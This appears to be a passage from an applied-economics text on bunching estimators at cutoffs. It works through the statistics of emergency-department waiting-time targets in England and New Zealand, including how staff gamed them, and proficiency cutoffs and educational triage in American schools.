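One reply is to accept a range instead of a single number. In *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2017) limit how steeply the unseen density can rise or fall, then calculate the smallest and largest elasticity that limit allows. To apply this to the spike of 140 cases, suppose the density is 100 cases per ten minutes at the cutoff and cannot change by more than 20 from one ten-minute stretch to the next. The reach is then between about 12 and 17 minutes. If the density can change by 50, the reach is at least 11 minutes but has no upper limit, because the density could fall to nearly zero and the remaining cases could come from a very wide, nearly empty range.

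The range can matter for policy. For self-employed married taxpayers in the United States, Bertanha and colleagues estimate that the elasticity is at least 0.48, while Saez's straight-line method gives 0.77. In a standard model of taxation, the best top tax rate would be 48% if the elasticity were 0.48 and 37% if it were 0.77. For unmarried self-employed taxpayers, the estimates depend much less on the assumptions.

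Goff uses a different restriction, which roughly means that the density cannot rise or fall too quickly compared with the share of cases on either side. He tested it on 27 published bunching papers by extracting the numbers from their graphs. The restriction usually held where a paper provided a comparison distribution, such as incomes before a reform. But it failed in a substantial minority of the papers, mostly those that studied something other than money. An analyst of waiting times or test scores should check that it holds before using it.

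Notches provide more information than kinks. Blomquist and colleagues and Bertanha and colleagues both prove that, in the simplest model, the elasticity can be calculated from the width of the empty range beyond a notch. In real data the range is not empty, so Waseem uses the people who remain there to estimate how often obstacles, such as inattention, prevent a move. If, in theory, nobody should stay between 241 and 250 minutes, the 40 patients in that bin would mean that obstacles stop 40% of the moves. Without those obstacles, the excess mass would be 140/0.6, or about 233. This calculation assumes that obstacles are equally common further from the cutoff, which may be wrong, since people there have less to gain from moving and are less likely to make the effort.

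Data that follow the same organisations over time can help when past results affect present ones. Marx shows that the standard method can then fail, even at a notch. A charity that holds its income down this year starts next year from a lower level, so the cutoff also changes incomes far from it. He therefore compares growth rates. Suppose one group of charities would reach the cutoff by growing 10% in a year, and another by growing 20%. The first group's growth rates will bunch just under 10%. The second group will have no bunching at that rate, so it can serve as the counterfactual. The approach suits yearly results for schools or hospital trusts. It is less useful for single emergency visits, because the length of a patient's stay does not depend on her stay the year before.

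A change in the rules can also supply a counterfactual. Blomquist and colleagues prove that two tax schedules can identify the elasticity if people's preferences stay the same and some people face different rates. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching (2024)* uses policy changes and a placebo group that does not face the kink to reconstruct the shape of the distribution near the cutoff.

A rough estimate of a spike's size is sometimes enough to rule out an explanation. Waseem's thesis describes a tax on companies in Pakistan, which paid 35% of profit or 0.5% of turnover, whichever was greater. The two are equal when profit is 1.43% of turnover. A company therefore had a strong incentive to overstate its costs until reported profit fell to that level, and no incentive to go further. Its incentive to change its actual output was almost the same on either side of that level. The excess mass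 was 4.44 bins of 0.214 percentage points each, or about 0.95 points of profit margin. The fitted curve matched the distribution for companies with a different cutoff, and the estimated spike was close to zero in a year when the rule did not apply. With honest reporting, the spikes across groups and years would have required output elasticities between 15 and 133, which are so unrealistic that even a large error in the counterfactual would not make that explanation plausible. Changes in evasion worth between 15% and 67% of profits could explain the spikes.

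Anagol and colleagues model imprecise targeting. They drop the window and use the spread of the bunching to estimate the average distance between the incomes available to each person. Among small South African businesses, they find elasticities between 0.2 and 0.5 at the middle and upper kinks, about twice as high as the standard method gives. They also find that businesses with paid tax advisers hit the cutoff more precisely, a difference the standard elasticity estimate does not detect. The method improves on the standard one only if its model of why people miss the cutoff is right.

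Recent work has made the limits of the method more exact. Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, proves that at a kink of a given size, more data cannot remove the ambiguity. Apart from constants, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is

√((γ + d)/(nd²)) + dˢ

up to a fixed maximum. Here n is the number of cases, d is the size of the kink, γ is the share of cases that would be exactly at the cutoff anyway, and s is a number up to 1 that describes how smooth the counterfactual is. The square root is sampling error, and dˢ is the ambiguity from not seeing the counterfactual. With γ = 0, s = 1, d = 0.1 and 10,000 cases, the two parts are about 0.03 and 0.1. A million cases would reduce the sampling error to 0.003 and leave the ambiguity at 0.1. A kink a tenth as large would reduce the ambiguity to 0.01, but with 10,000 cases the sampling error would rise to 0.1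 because so few people would bunch.

Huang also finds that a common way of calculating confidence intervals fails when bunching is rare. If a sample contains nobody at the cutoff, the interval shrinks to the single value zero, which looks like certainty that people do not respond. Huang's replacement remains valid in small samples, but its intervals can be very wide.

### Which way the errors go

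Round-number heaping usually makes the spike look too large, because targets tend to be round numbers. Waseem found that self-employed Pakistanis often reported incomes in multiples of 5,000 or 10,000 rupees, including at cutoffs where the tax rose. He corrected for this by measuring the heaps at similar round numbers where the tax did not change. If a hospital's histogram had 30 extra patients at 180 minutes and again at 210, an analyst could attribute about 30 of the 140 extra patients near 240 to rounding. Heaping has the opposite effect when the round number is on the unrewarded side. If a stay of exactly 240 minutes counted as a failure, the heap there would hide part of the shortage of patients on the failing side.

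Accurate records can have heaps too. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2020) found that hourly wages in administrative data bunch at round numbers, and that misreporting by workers cannot explain it. Their evidence suggests that employers don't set wages very precisely. Researchers therefore still need to compare the cutoff with other round numbers, even after checking that the records are true.

A polynomial curve that is too high inside the window understates the excess mass, and one that is too low overstates it. If the curve in the invented example were at 110 instead of 100, the excess mass would be 120. The missing mass would reach 120 with the far edge at 260 minutes, so the search would stop there and the masses would match even though the curve was wrong. With the curve at 90, the excess mass would be 160 and the missing mass would never exceed 100, so the analyst would see that something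 was wrong. Equal masses therefore don't prove that the curve is right, because the procedure looks for a window that makes them equal.

Song (2024), in *Identification and Inference in General Bunching Designs*, shows how much the polynomial's degree can matter. In the American tax data that Saez used, the standard estimate of the elasticity for married taxpayers falls from 0.44 to 0.30 as the degree rises from seven to ten. Song blames part of the problem on the usual correction at kinks, which raises the curve beyond the cutoff by a constant proportion. People who face a higher tax rate reduce their incomes, so Song moves their incomes back to where they would have been under the lower rate and then fits the polynomial. With this correction, the estimate is 0.41 at degree ten and hardly changes between degrees five and eleven. This stability is reassuring, but Song still has to assume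 that the counterfactual is smooth enough for its visible parts to determine the hidden part.

A surplus or shortage outside the window biases the estimate by distorting the fitted curve. Surplus that spills out of the window pulls the curve up and makes the spike look too small. In simulations by Anagol and colleagues, this reduced the estimated elasticity by as much as half, and over 90% of the 95% confidence intervals missed the true value. A shortage outside the window has the opposite effect. In the invented example, if the window ended at 250 minutes, the low bins beyond it would pull the curve down and inflate the excess mass.

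A wider window reduces both errors, but the polynomial must then be interpolated across a longer gap. Widening the window also cannot reveal a change that affects every stay equally, because the bins used to fit the curve would already include that change.

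## Separating false records from real changes: the four-hour emergency target

A histogram of waiting times cannot show whether staff moved patients out before the deadline or altered their recorded departure times. Researchers therefore need other evidence, such as odd patterns in the recorded minutes, what happened to the patients afterwards, or a second measurement that nobody has a reason to alter. They have tried all of these on England's four-hour target and a similar six-hour target in New Zealand, with rather different results.

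### How the target reached the staff

The English target combines two thresholds. Each patient's stay should last no more than 240 minutes, and since 2010 each hospital has had to meet that limit for at least 95% of its patients. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) studies a period when hospitals' finances depended on both thresholds. According to a 2019 manuscript of the paper, a hospital that missed the 95% threshold in a given week in 2011/12 paid about $300 for every patient who had stayed more than four hours, compared with the roughly $140 it earned for treating an average emergency patient.

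A typical department had about 1,500 visits a week, so 75 patients could stay past four hours without any fine. The 76th would cost the hospital $22,800, because the fine then applied to all 76, and each one after that would cost another $300. So even a hospital that was certain to miss 95% had a reason to hurry every patient, unlike a manager who has lost a fixed bonus and can stop trying. Hospital managers and doctors also told Gruber and colleagues that they tried to meet the limit every day and to get the share of patients within it as high as possible.

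Computer systems added to this pressure on staff by tracking each patient's time in the department and alerting doctors at set points, often by changing the colour of the patient's name after three hours. Most departments also employed somebody to watch the clock and warn doctors that a decision was due. With this much monitoring, staff could plausibly get a patient out at minute 235 without altering the records, but they also knew exactly which records they would need to alter to meet the target.

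### What changed for patients

Gruber and colleagues used records of 24.7 million visits to 184 major emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They applied the standard bunching estimator to ten-minute bins, with a tenth-degree polynomial. They set the near edge of the window at 180 minutes by eye and the far edge at 400 minutes by searching for the point where the excess and missing masses were equal.

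Inside that window, the target shortened the average stay by 21 minutes, or 8%. Patients whose stays fell from over four hours to under four hours left an average of 59 minutes earlier. Across all visits, the target shortened stays by an average of 7 minutes, which implies that roughly 12% of visits moved from over four hours to under.

Doctors also made different decisions. They ordered about 5% more tests, apparently because testing led to a decision faster than watching the patient for longer. They also increased the share of patients admitted to hospital by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12%. Roughly three-quarters of these extra patients would otherwise have been sent home, and the rest would have gone to another clinic or hospital.

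The extra admissions did not lead to a statistically significant increase in days spent in hospital or in the number of procedures. Gruber and colleagues conclude that many were placeholders, which ended the wait measured by the four-hour target but led to little treatment. The government still paid for them, and its payments for inpatient care rose by about 5%.

The most surprising result is that deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, among patients affected by the target. The reduction was about 3% after a year, so some of the patients saved in the first 30 days died later in the year. If the benefit lasted only that one year, the extra payments came to about $43,000 for each year of life saved.

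An admission made only to meet the four-hour target is gaming, but getting a stroke patient to a specialist an hour sooner serves the target's purpose, even if the doctor was mainly worried about the time limit. The spike at four hours seems to include both kinds of case.

### Testing whether the changes were real

All of this assumes that the recorded times are roughly accurate. To check them, Gruber and colleagues looked at the final digit of each recorded stay. In accurate records, stays should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often. If staff were changing 247 and 252 minutes to 240, there would be too many zeros. The researchers estimated from the digits that staff had miscoded less than 1% of records. Even if all of these belonged to patients whose stays seemed to shift from over four hours to within the target, they would explain less than a tenth of that shift.

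However, the test detects only crude falsification. A clerk who replaced late times with a mixture of 233, 236 and 238 minutes would leave the digits fairly even. So would a nurse who marked patients as gone while they were still waiting for a porter, because the computer would record the actual minute she pressed the button.

Gruber and colleagues add that 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12. If falsifying times were easy, these hospitals could have altered a few more records and avoided the fines. This is good evidence that some hospitals could not or would not falsify enough records to pass, but weaker evidence about the hospitals that did pass.

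The outcomes are harder to attribute to false records, since recording a false departure time cannot prevent a death. But comparing death rates before and after the four-hour mark would be misleading. Patients who stay longer tend to be sicker, so moving their departures to before four hours raises the death rate there even if their treatment does not change. Gruber and colleagues call this the *composition effect*. The *distortion effect* is the change the target causes in what happens to patients of the same kind.

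The following invented numbers are close to their estimates. They describe 1,000 patients recorded as leaving between 180 and 240 minutes.

| | Patients | Admissions | Deaths within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have left by 240 minutes anyway | 600 | 180 | 12 |
| Moved from after 240 minutes | 400 | 200 | 16 |
| Expected total if treatment did not change | 1,000 | 380 | 28 |
| Actual total | 1,000 | 426 | 24 |

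The death rate in this range was 2.4%, higher than the 2% expected without the target, because the group now includes 400 sicker patients. The right comparison is with the 28 deaths expected from this mixture of patients. There were four fewer deaths than that, a fall of 14%, and 46 more admissions than expected, a rise of 12%. If staff had only altered the times, the actual and expected totals would have matched.

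The estimate of 16 expected deaths among the moved patients depends on a *no-selection assumption*. Nobody can observe how these patients would have fared without the target, so Gruber and colleagues assume that they were like the patients who stayed past four hours, after adjusting for how long each would have stayed. If staff chose healthier patients to hurry, this estimate would be too high. In the example, the benefit would disappear if the moved patients had a 3% risk of dying instead of 4%.

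To test this assumption, Gruber and colleagues ran a *placebo test*, which applies the same calculation to things the target cannot have changed. The target cannot change a patient's age, so if the average age before the line differed from the age expected from the mixture, staff must have been selecting patients by age or by something related to it. Age passed the test, as did the share of patients who arrived by ambulance.

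Sex and past illness narrowly failed the test. The proportion of women was half a percentage point higher than expected, and the score for past illness was 4% higher. This does not threaten the main result, because hurrying sicker patients would make the target look less beneficial than it was. Gruber and colleagues also combined the traits into a predicted risk of death, which passed. But the traits explained only 6% of the variation in deaths, so staff could still have selected patients by something they could see at the bedside that was not in the records.

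In a typical department, only three or four patients were approaching the four-hour limit at any one time, and about as many doctors were on duty. Staff therefore rarely had many patients to choose from if they wanted to pick the easy ones.

The pattern of deaths also fits real changes in care. Patients with more severe diagnoses had larger reductions in waiting time and deaths, but no larger increase in admissions. When wards were crowded, the target caused fewer extra admissions than at other times but reduced deaths by about as much. This suggests that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, saved lives. About 70% of the reduction was in deaths from circulatory, respiratory and digestive conditions, many of which need quick treatment. Deaths from cancer, where an hour in an emergency department should make little difference, did not fall significantly.

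Gruber and colleagues found signs that hurrying some patients can delay others. When many people were close to the four-hour limit, new arrivals who would normally stay between three and four hours waited longer. New arrivals who would normally leave sooner showed no delay related to the limit. If this pattern holds generally, the estimator covers the patients who were delayed as well as those who were hurried.

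England has no systematic records of waiting times from before 2004, so Gruber and colleagues could not show that the spike was absent before the target. They could only point to a large American hospital whose waiting times have no spike at four hours, and they acknowledge that it is not a natural comparison. The lack of earlier records also kept them from measuring the full effect of introducing the target, which led hospitals to hire staff and buy new computer systems. Their estimates instead describe what would happen if the reward disappeared and everything else stayed in place.

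### New Zealand's two clocks

New Zealand's government introduced its target in July 2009, requiring that 95% of patients leave the emergency department within six hours. There were no fines for missing it, but the health ministry published results every quarter, and a chief executive whose hospitals did badly could expect a phone call about the results.

Tenbensel, Chalmers and colleagues (2017), in *New Zealand's emergency department target*, studied four hospitals that handled about a quarter of the country's emergency visits. They had records from before the target, and they timed each visit in two ways. The *reported stay*, which counted towards the target, ended when a patient moved to a short-stay unit, where staff observe people who may need a full admission. The *total stay* included the time in that unit.

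Both measures should fall if a hospital treats its patients faster, but only the reported stay should fall if staff move patients to another bed to continue waiting. The table gives the median stay in hours.

| | 2008 | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four hospitals, reported | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| All four hospitals, total | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Hospital 4, reported | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Hospital 4, total | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

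Between 2008 and 2010, the reported median for all four hospitals fell by 0.6 hours and the total by 0.4, so most of the early improvement was real. Over the next two years, the reported median fell by another 0.4 hours, while the total rose slightly. Interviews and surveys support this timing. The hospitals made most of their improvements to patient flow in 2009 and 2010, and two of them opened larger departments and short-stay units in 2011.

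Hospital 4 is the extreme case. Its share of patients within six hours rose from 72% to 92% in one quarter of 2011, after the new unit opened. By 2012, a quarter of its patients' reported stays exceeded 5.0 hours, while a quarter of their total stays exceeded 12.9 hours.

The gap between the two measures does not prove that every transfer was gaming. A short-stay unit can be the right place for a patient who needs watching overnight, and a bed there is better than a trolley in a corridor. Some hospitals could not separate these units from medical and surgical ones, so the total stay may include some ordinary ward treatment. The four hospitals also had about 9% more emergency visits in 2012 than in 2010, so keeping the total stay level was something of an achievement. Still, the reported figures gave the false impression that patients were getting through the hospital ever faster.

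Comparing the two clocks can miss a false record. If a nurse records that a patient has left for an ordinary ward while he is still in the emergency department, both clocks stop too early. To detect this, a researcher would need a separate record, such as the time the ward received him.

In *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019) looked for altered times in the same four hospitals. They calculated what share of the stays recorded as 360 to 369 minutes were exactly 360. With honest records and no target, that share should be about 10%. According to Lines's (2020) commentary on the study, *Games People Play*, it ranged from 11% to 38% after the target began.

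In this version of the final-digit test, real hurrying can look like falsification. Suppose ten patients would normally leave in each minute, and staff speed up half of those due to leave between 361 and 369 minutes so that they leave shortly before the limit. That leaves ten patients at 360 and 45 in the nine minutes after it, so the share at exactly 360 rises to 18% although every record is true. A share of 38% is harder to explain this way, but the test alone cannot establish whether records were falsified.

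The interviews are stronger evidence. Staff at all four hospitals described marking patients as gone when they were still in the department, a practice known as clock-stopping. Staff raised this themselves, as the interviewer had not asked about gaming. Some objected to it. One thought it unsafe to scan patients out before they had left, and another had told colleagues to stop because staff needed to know who was in the department.

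Tenbensel and colleagues also measured the spikes among patients admitted to wards by taking the percentage who left in the 15 minutes up to the six-hour limit and subtracting the average for the 15-minute periods on either side. In 2009 only Hospital 2, which had set its own six-hour goal in 2008, had a visible spike, and it was small. By 2012 the spikes were about four percentage points at three hospitals and more than eight at Hospital 1. These results show spikes appearing after the target began, which the English data could not show.

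Hospital 4 had another unusual pattern, which an analyst who examined only the histogram around six hours would have missed. In 2012, 24% of its emergency patients had recorded stays of less than 15 minutes. Family doctors had referred many of these patients, and the hospital sent them straight to the short-stay unit. The emergency staff did not treat them, but the hospital counted them as emergency visits that had met the target. With 24 of every 100 visits certain to meet the target, five of the other 76 patients could overstay without the hospital missing 95%. Without the 24 short stays, the limit would have been 3.8.

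The hospitals gamed more as they got closer to the target, which fits the idea that a cutoff most influences those who can nearly reach it. Hospital 3 never reached 95%, and its staff somewhat resisted altering records. At Hospital 1, the chief executive put heavy pressure on an emergency department that had few spare beds, and staff resorted to putting patients in ward corridors and recording false departure times. Hospital 4's senior managers had more resources and built their strategy around the new unit. Nobody from outside checked the times at any of the four hospitals. Tenbensel and colleagues recommend independent checks, as does Lines.

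The contrast with England may be smaller than it seems. An English department could also stop its clock by admitting a patient, and Gruber and colleagues found many admissions that involved little treatment. They measured ward stays in days, so they might have missed an hour of waiting that moved from the emergency department to a ward. The reduction in deaths is good evidence that some patients got treatment sooner, but it does not show that the full 59-minute saving was real.

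The low rate of miscoding that Gruber and colleagues found in England from 2011 to 2013 may not apply to earlier years. Tenbensel and colleagues cite a study of 15 English departments from 2003 to 2006, led by Suzanne Mason. The median stay fell in the first year and then stopped falling, but the share of patients whose stays were within four hours kept rising. Patients who needed a ward bed waited longer each year. Audits of the English target also produced very different results from the hospitals' own figures.

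### England since the pandemic

English hospitals were close to the 95% standard during the years that Gruber and colleagues studied, but they are now far below it. The national figure of 74.9% for 2025-26 includes minor injury units, and the National Audit Office puts the figure for major departments alone at 60.9%. The share of patients who stayed 12 hours or more has risen from about 3% before the pandemic to about 10%.

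Once a patient has waited four hours, the target gives staff no further reason to hurry, so it may have contributed to these very long waits. But hospitals have also become fuller. On average, 92% of their beds were occupied in 2025-26, and patients admitted from A&E stayed for 8.1 days, compared with 7.3 before the pandemic. Long waits would probably have become more common under those conditions even without the target.

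The government has since added other cutoffs. Its 2025 plan capped the share of visits lasting 12 hours or more at 10%, which gives hospitals a reason to get patients out just before the twelfth hour. The interim goals for the four-hour target were 76% for March 2024 and 78% for March 2025 and March 2026. Each applied to a single month, so hospitals could benefit from a special effort in March even if they did not keep it up.

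Financial incentives reinforced the focus on March. NHS England's *Urgent and emergency care capital incentive scheme* for 2024 offered £2 million each to the ten trusts with the best four-hour results that month and to the ten that had improved most since January. A larger scheme followed in 2025, with £150 million to award, and some of its prizes depended only on results in March. Boothman, Pinedo and Boyle (2025) analysed it in *Capital Incentive Schemes* for the Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM), which represents emergency doctors.

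One trust raised its share of patients meeting the four-hour target from 67.1% in February 2025 to 88.4% in March. Three trusts that had risen into the top ten fell out in April, when their results dropped by between 2.3 and 7.1 percentage points. Some decline was likely by chance alone, because trusts that win a prize for an unusually good month tend to do less well the next. But a rise of 21 points is much too large to be explained by chance.

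Clinicians in departments that improved sharply told Boothman and colleagues what had changed. One department got an extra porter and a manager who stayed until ten at night to solve problems. Senior staff pressed the wards to send patients home, and patients were reaching the adult wards within four hours for the first time in months. If this account is accurate, much of the improvement was real while it lasted. It also raises the question of why the hospital didn't work this way all year.

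The national figures changed much less. The share of patients within four hours rose from 73.4% in February 2025 to 75% in March, then slipped in April. The rise over the same two months of 2024 was twice as large. The share also rose 1.9 points between December 2024 and January 2025, with no obvious link to the prizes. Boothman and colleagues conclude that the national changes in March may be normal variation.

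Some trusts also scored better because of how NHS England counted their patients. It added visits at nearby minor injury units to the figures for major departments, which raised one trust's yearly result from 65.8% to 83.3%. In the two contests for the highest four-hour share, six trusts would not have reached the top ten without this rule. The trusts had not falsified anything, and NHS England intended the rule to encourage them to direct minor cases elsewhere. But the higher percentages are not evidence of faster care in the major departments.

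NHS England tried again in March 2026, offering £80 million. According to RCEM's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance ‘no cause for celebration’* (2026), a trust could qualify if its major department got 90% of patients out within four hours and kept fewer than 5% for 12 hours or more. Trusts that improved most on the four-hour measure and reduced their 12-hour waits could also receive a share. The condition on 12-hour waits made it harder to win by neglecting the sickest patients. Most trusts, however, had little chance of reaching 90%. In the December 2025 results in NHS England's *Integrated Performance Report* (2026), only two trusts were above 90%, and one was an eye hospital.

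The same report, a paper for NHS England's board in February, contains a plan to reach 78% in March by concentrating on children, patients who do not need admission, and "near miss" breaches, meaning patients who would stay only slightly more than four hours. A threshold reward should produce behaviour very close to this, and here the national body was encouraging it. Ian Higginson, RCEM's president, told HSJ (2026), a health service magazine, that hurrying such patients would not help an elderly person who was waiting 12 hours or more for a bed.

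NHS Providers, which represents trusts, gives national results of 72.5% for January 2026, 74.1% for February and 77.1% for March, the last just short of the goal. We cannot tell from these percentages whether the push on near misses worked. Suppose that 74 out of 100 patients leave within four hours. Staff could raise this to 77 by getting three patients out at minute 235 instead of minute 250, which would save 45 minutes in total. They could also reach 77 by getting three patients out at minute 230 who would otherwise have stayed for 12 hours, which would save more than 24 hours. Or they could reach it by recording earlier departure times for three patients without moving them any sooner.

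A histogram would distinguish the small saving from the large one. If staff had concentrated on near misses, the spike before four hours should have grown in March, with a deeper trough just after it and little change among the longest waits, and then shrunk in April. Wyatt's histogram cannot be used for this because it covers 2015/16, when about 92% of patients left within four hours. Researchers would need each trust's distribution of waits in the months before, during and after the scheme. They would also need the times patients reached the wards, to separate real departures from false ones.

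The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, reports recent medians in its regularly updated charts, *A&E waiting times*. In March 2026, half of all patients left within 2 hours 59 minutes, and half of those who did not need admission left within 2 hours 27 minutes. For patients who needed a bed, the median had fallen from a peak of 7 hours 39 minutes in December 2022 to less than four hours. That median could result from a spike just before the limit or from a smooth distribution centred near it. The data are provisional, and several hospitals' records fail NHS England's quality checks.

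## Finding distortion that leaves no spike: proficiency cutoffs in American schools

Emergency staff can watch the clock as a patient approaches four hours, but a teacher can only give some pupils more help, based on a guess in the autumn about who is likely to pass in the spring. Because this control is so imprecise, exam scores should show no spike at the cutoff unless somebody alters the marked papers. To find the distortion, researchers have to look at which pupils improve.

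### How No Child Left Behind judged schools

Most of the research concerns No Child Left Behind, a law that Congress passed in 2001. It required every state to test pupils in reading and maths each year from third to eighth grade (roughly ages 8 to 14) and to choose a score that counted as *proficient*. Schools were judged mainly by the share of their pupils who reached that score. As Ho and Polikoff (2025) explain in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, each state had to raise the required share in steps from its 2002 level to 100% by 2014. A school that kept missing its targets had to let pupils transfer, then offer tutoring, and could eventually face closure or a state takeover.

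The targets also applied separately to groups such as poor pupils and pupils with disabilities, and a school failed if any group missed one. But a school could pass with a share of proficient pupils well below the target. Ho and Polikoff give the example of a school with 100 pupils, of whom 50 are proficient, and a target of 75%. Under a rule called Safe Harbor, the school could pass by reducing the number of pupils who weren't proficient by a tenth, which meant five more proficient pupils. California also allowed for statistical uncertainty, so the school would need only two instead of five there.

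For such a school, two pupils close to the line mattered a great deal, while improvements that did not carry a pupil over it added nothing to the share.

### Which pupils are worth helping

Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, tested whether this changed who benefited in Chicago. Their 2007 working paper starts with a model of a school that can give any pupil extra teaching. The school tries to minimise

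penalty for the expected number of failures + cost of all the extra teaching.

Suppose the pass mark is 60 and luck moves scores up or down with a standard deviation of five points. The school values each extra pass as much as 100 hours of teaching, and raising a pupil's expected score by one point takes four hours. The school then does best to raise every pupil it helps to an expected score of about 66, which gives them an 88% chance of passing. A pupil with an expected score of 50 needs 64 hours, and his chance of passing rises from 2% to 88%. That gain is worth about 86 hours to the school, so it helps him. A pupil with an expected score of 40 needs 104 hours for a gain worth 88 hours, so he gets no help. The school helps only pupils whose expected scores are between about 44 and 66.

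The most help goes to the weakest pupils who are still worth helping, and pupils just below them get none. In practice this drop would be less abrupt, because teachers don't know exactly how able each pupil is.

If the state raises the pass mark to 70, the school helps pupils who expect between about 54 and 76. The pupil at 50 loses his extra teaching and a pupil at 70 gains some. A higher standard may therefore hurt the weakest pupils. But in Neal and Schanzenbach's model, the penalty for each further failure is larger than for the last. Because a harder exam produces more failures, it can also make each pass more valuable to the school and lead the school to help pupils further below the pass mark.

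The law required schools to make every pupil proficient by 2014, which in principle gave them a reason not to ignore anybody. Neal and Schanzenbach doubted that anyone would enforce the 100% target. Even if schools took it seriously, an eighth grader who read at a fifth-grade level would leave long before the deadline, and a teacher was unlikely to make him proficient in a year.

### Chicago before and after the reforms

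The Illinois state exam had few consequences for Chicago's schools until 2002, when it suddenly began to determine their standing under No Child Left Behind. Neal and Schanzenbach compared pupils who took the fifth-grade exam that year with those who took it in 2001. Both groups had taken the third-grade exam two years earlier, when little depended on it.

They sorted the pupils into tenths by third-grade score. Within each tenth, they used the 2001 group to estimate how third-grade scores predicted fifth-grade scores, then used that relationship to predict the fifth-grade scores the 2002 group would have had without the law. The estimated effect is the average difference between the 2002 group's actual and predicted scores.

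Pupils in the third to ninth tenths did better than predicted in both subjects. The largest gains were in the sixth tenth, at more than 0.13 standard deviations in maths and just under 0.1 in reading. (A gain of 0.1 would move an average pupil past about 4% of the others.) In the bottom two tenths, three of the four estimates were negative. The only statistically significant one was a fall of about 0.04 standard deviations in maths for the weakest tenth.

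These weakest pupils had less than a 10% chance of reaching either standard. Pupils in the fifth decile had a chance of just over 20% in maths and just under 35% in reading. The gains in the third decile are harder to explain with the model, since those pupils had only a modest chance of passing. They may have benefited from teaching aimed at others, or teachers may have known which of them were likely to improve.

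An earlier reform produced the same pattern. From 1996, Chicago decided which elementary schools to put on probation mainly by how many pupils reached the national average in reading. Fifth graders in the middle of the range then made about an extra month of progress in reading, while those at the top and bottom gained nothing or lost a little.

Sixth graders faced a second, much lower cutoff. Those who scored below it had to attend summer school and might have to repeat the year. Even the weakest tenth had almost a 20% chance of reaching this cutoff in each subject. Sixth graders gained more than fifth graders at every level, with some evidence of gains even in the weakest tenth. Pupils in the third and fourth tenths gained more than two months. These results suggest that the benefits of a cutoff depend on where it is. But sixth graders also had their own reason to work harder, so their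 extra gains may not show that teachers had moved their attention.

As a check, Neal and Schanzenbach compared the fifth graders of 2004 and 2005, two groups that both took their exams under No Child Left Behind. Some scores differed, but pupils in the middle did not gain relative to those at the bottom, which makes it less likely that the 2002 pattern reflected ordinary changes from year to year. But nobody had measured how teachers spent their time. Schools might have switched to a curriculum that suited pupils in the middle, which would produce the same scores without any teacher deciding to neglect anyone.

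### Sorting pupils in Texas

Observers inside schools saw some of those decisions. In *Below the bubble*, Booher-Jennings (2005) described how an urban elementary school in Texas responded to the state's rating system. She called its methods *educational triage*, a term from earlier research on English schools. A newspaper column about her work, *TAKS push not so equal*, explains that teachers gave a practice exam in the autumn and used the results to divide pupils into those who would pass, those who needed remedial teaching, and the "bubble kids" in between.

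In Education Next's *Accountability Incentives*, the education researcher Matthew Springer quotes a later article of hers, which describes a consultant who told teachers to mark the safe pupils green, the hopeless ones red and those who could pass with a little help yellow. The consultant told them to concentrate on the yellow pupils, who would give "the biggest return on your investment".

Some pupils did not count towards the rating, for example because they had joined after an October deadline. According to a second column, *Is TAKS approach fair?*, one teacher had ten such pupils in her class and said that she gave them lower priority. In 2005, one Dallas elementary school excluded 20% of its pupils from its results because they had arrived too late. The deadline was another cutoff that affected which children got a teacher's attention.

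To find out how common this was beyond one school, Reback (2008), in *Teaching to the rating*, examined the scores of individual pupils across Texas in the 1990s. How much a pupil's improvement helped a school depended on how close the pupil was to passing and how close the school was to a better rating. According to Neal and Schanzenbach's summary, pupils improved more when their improvement was likely to help the rating more. A summary in Education Week (2008) adds that schools improved particular pupils' reading at the expense of those pupils' maths and other pupils' reading.

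In the 2006 draft, Reback also reported that when many pupils' maths scores mattered to a school's rating, their low-achieving classmates did better than expected in maths, while relatively high achievers did not. Some schools had apparently changed how they taught whole classes as well as singling out particular pupils. Reback considered it a matter of opinion whether this was good or bad, because a government might want exactly that, for schools to bring pupils who lack basic skills up to a minimum standard.

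### Why other studies found no triage

Springer found no triage in the maths scores of about 300,000 pupils in a western state from 2002 to 2005. Pupils took one exam in the autumn and another in the spring, and within days of the autumn exam schools received a prediction of each pupil's spring score. Teachers could therefore identify the pupils near the proficiency cutoff.

In schools that had missed their targets the year before, Springer found that the weakest pupils gained the most, about 0.20 standard deviations, roughly twice the gain of pupils expected to finish just below proficiency. Pupils already proficient did not lose ground. Springer had expected triage to produce a different pattern, with the largest gains close to the proficiency cutoff and smaller gains on both sides.

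*Regression to the mean* complicates such studies. A very low score is usually partly bad luck, so pupils with the lowest scores tend to do better next time even without extra help. Suppose a fifth of the variation in autumn scores is luck. A pupil who scores two standard deviations below average in the autumn will then, on average, score 1.6 below in the spring. He will seem to have gained 0.4, twice the effect that Springer found. The best pupils will seem to have declined. An analyst who ignored this could mistake neglect of the weakest pupils for progress.

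Both studies correct for regression to the mean, but they use different baselines. Neal and Schanzenbach compared pupils with those who had similar earlier scores and took the exam before the reform. Springer divided pupils into 20 groups by their autumn scores and measured each pupil's gain relative to others in the same group. His method can detect triage only if some schools practised it more than others. If every school in the state had given pupils near the line an extra five points, the average for those groups would also have risen by five, and no pupil's relative gain would have changed. Springer had good reason to expect differences between schools, since failing schools were under more pressure, but passing schools also had a target to meet the following year.

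The difficulty of the exam may explain more of the disagreement. In Springer's state, 53% to 90% of pupils were proficient in maths, depending on the grade and year. In Chicago, an average fifth grader had about a one-in-five chance of reaching proficiency. Where the standard is easy, the pupils near the line are weak ones, so helping them looks like helping the weakest. Neal and Schanzenbach's model also predicts that help increases further below the line, rather than peaking at it, until pupils are too far below to reach proficiency. If most weak pupils in Springer's state could reach it, a cutoff could have produced his results, although they could equally come from schools that simply wanted to help every struggling pupil.

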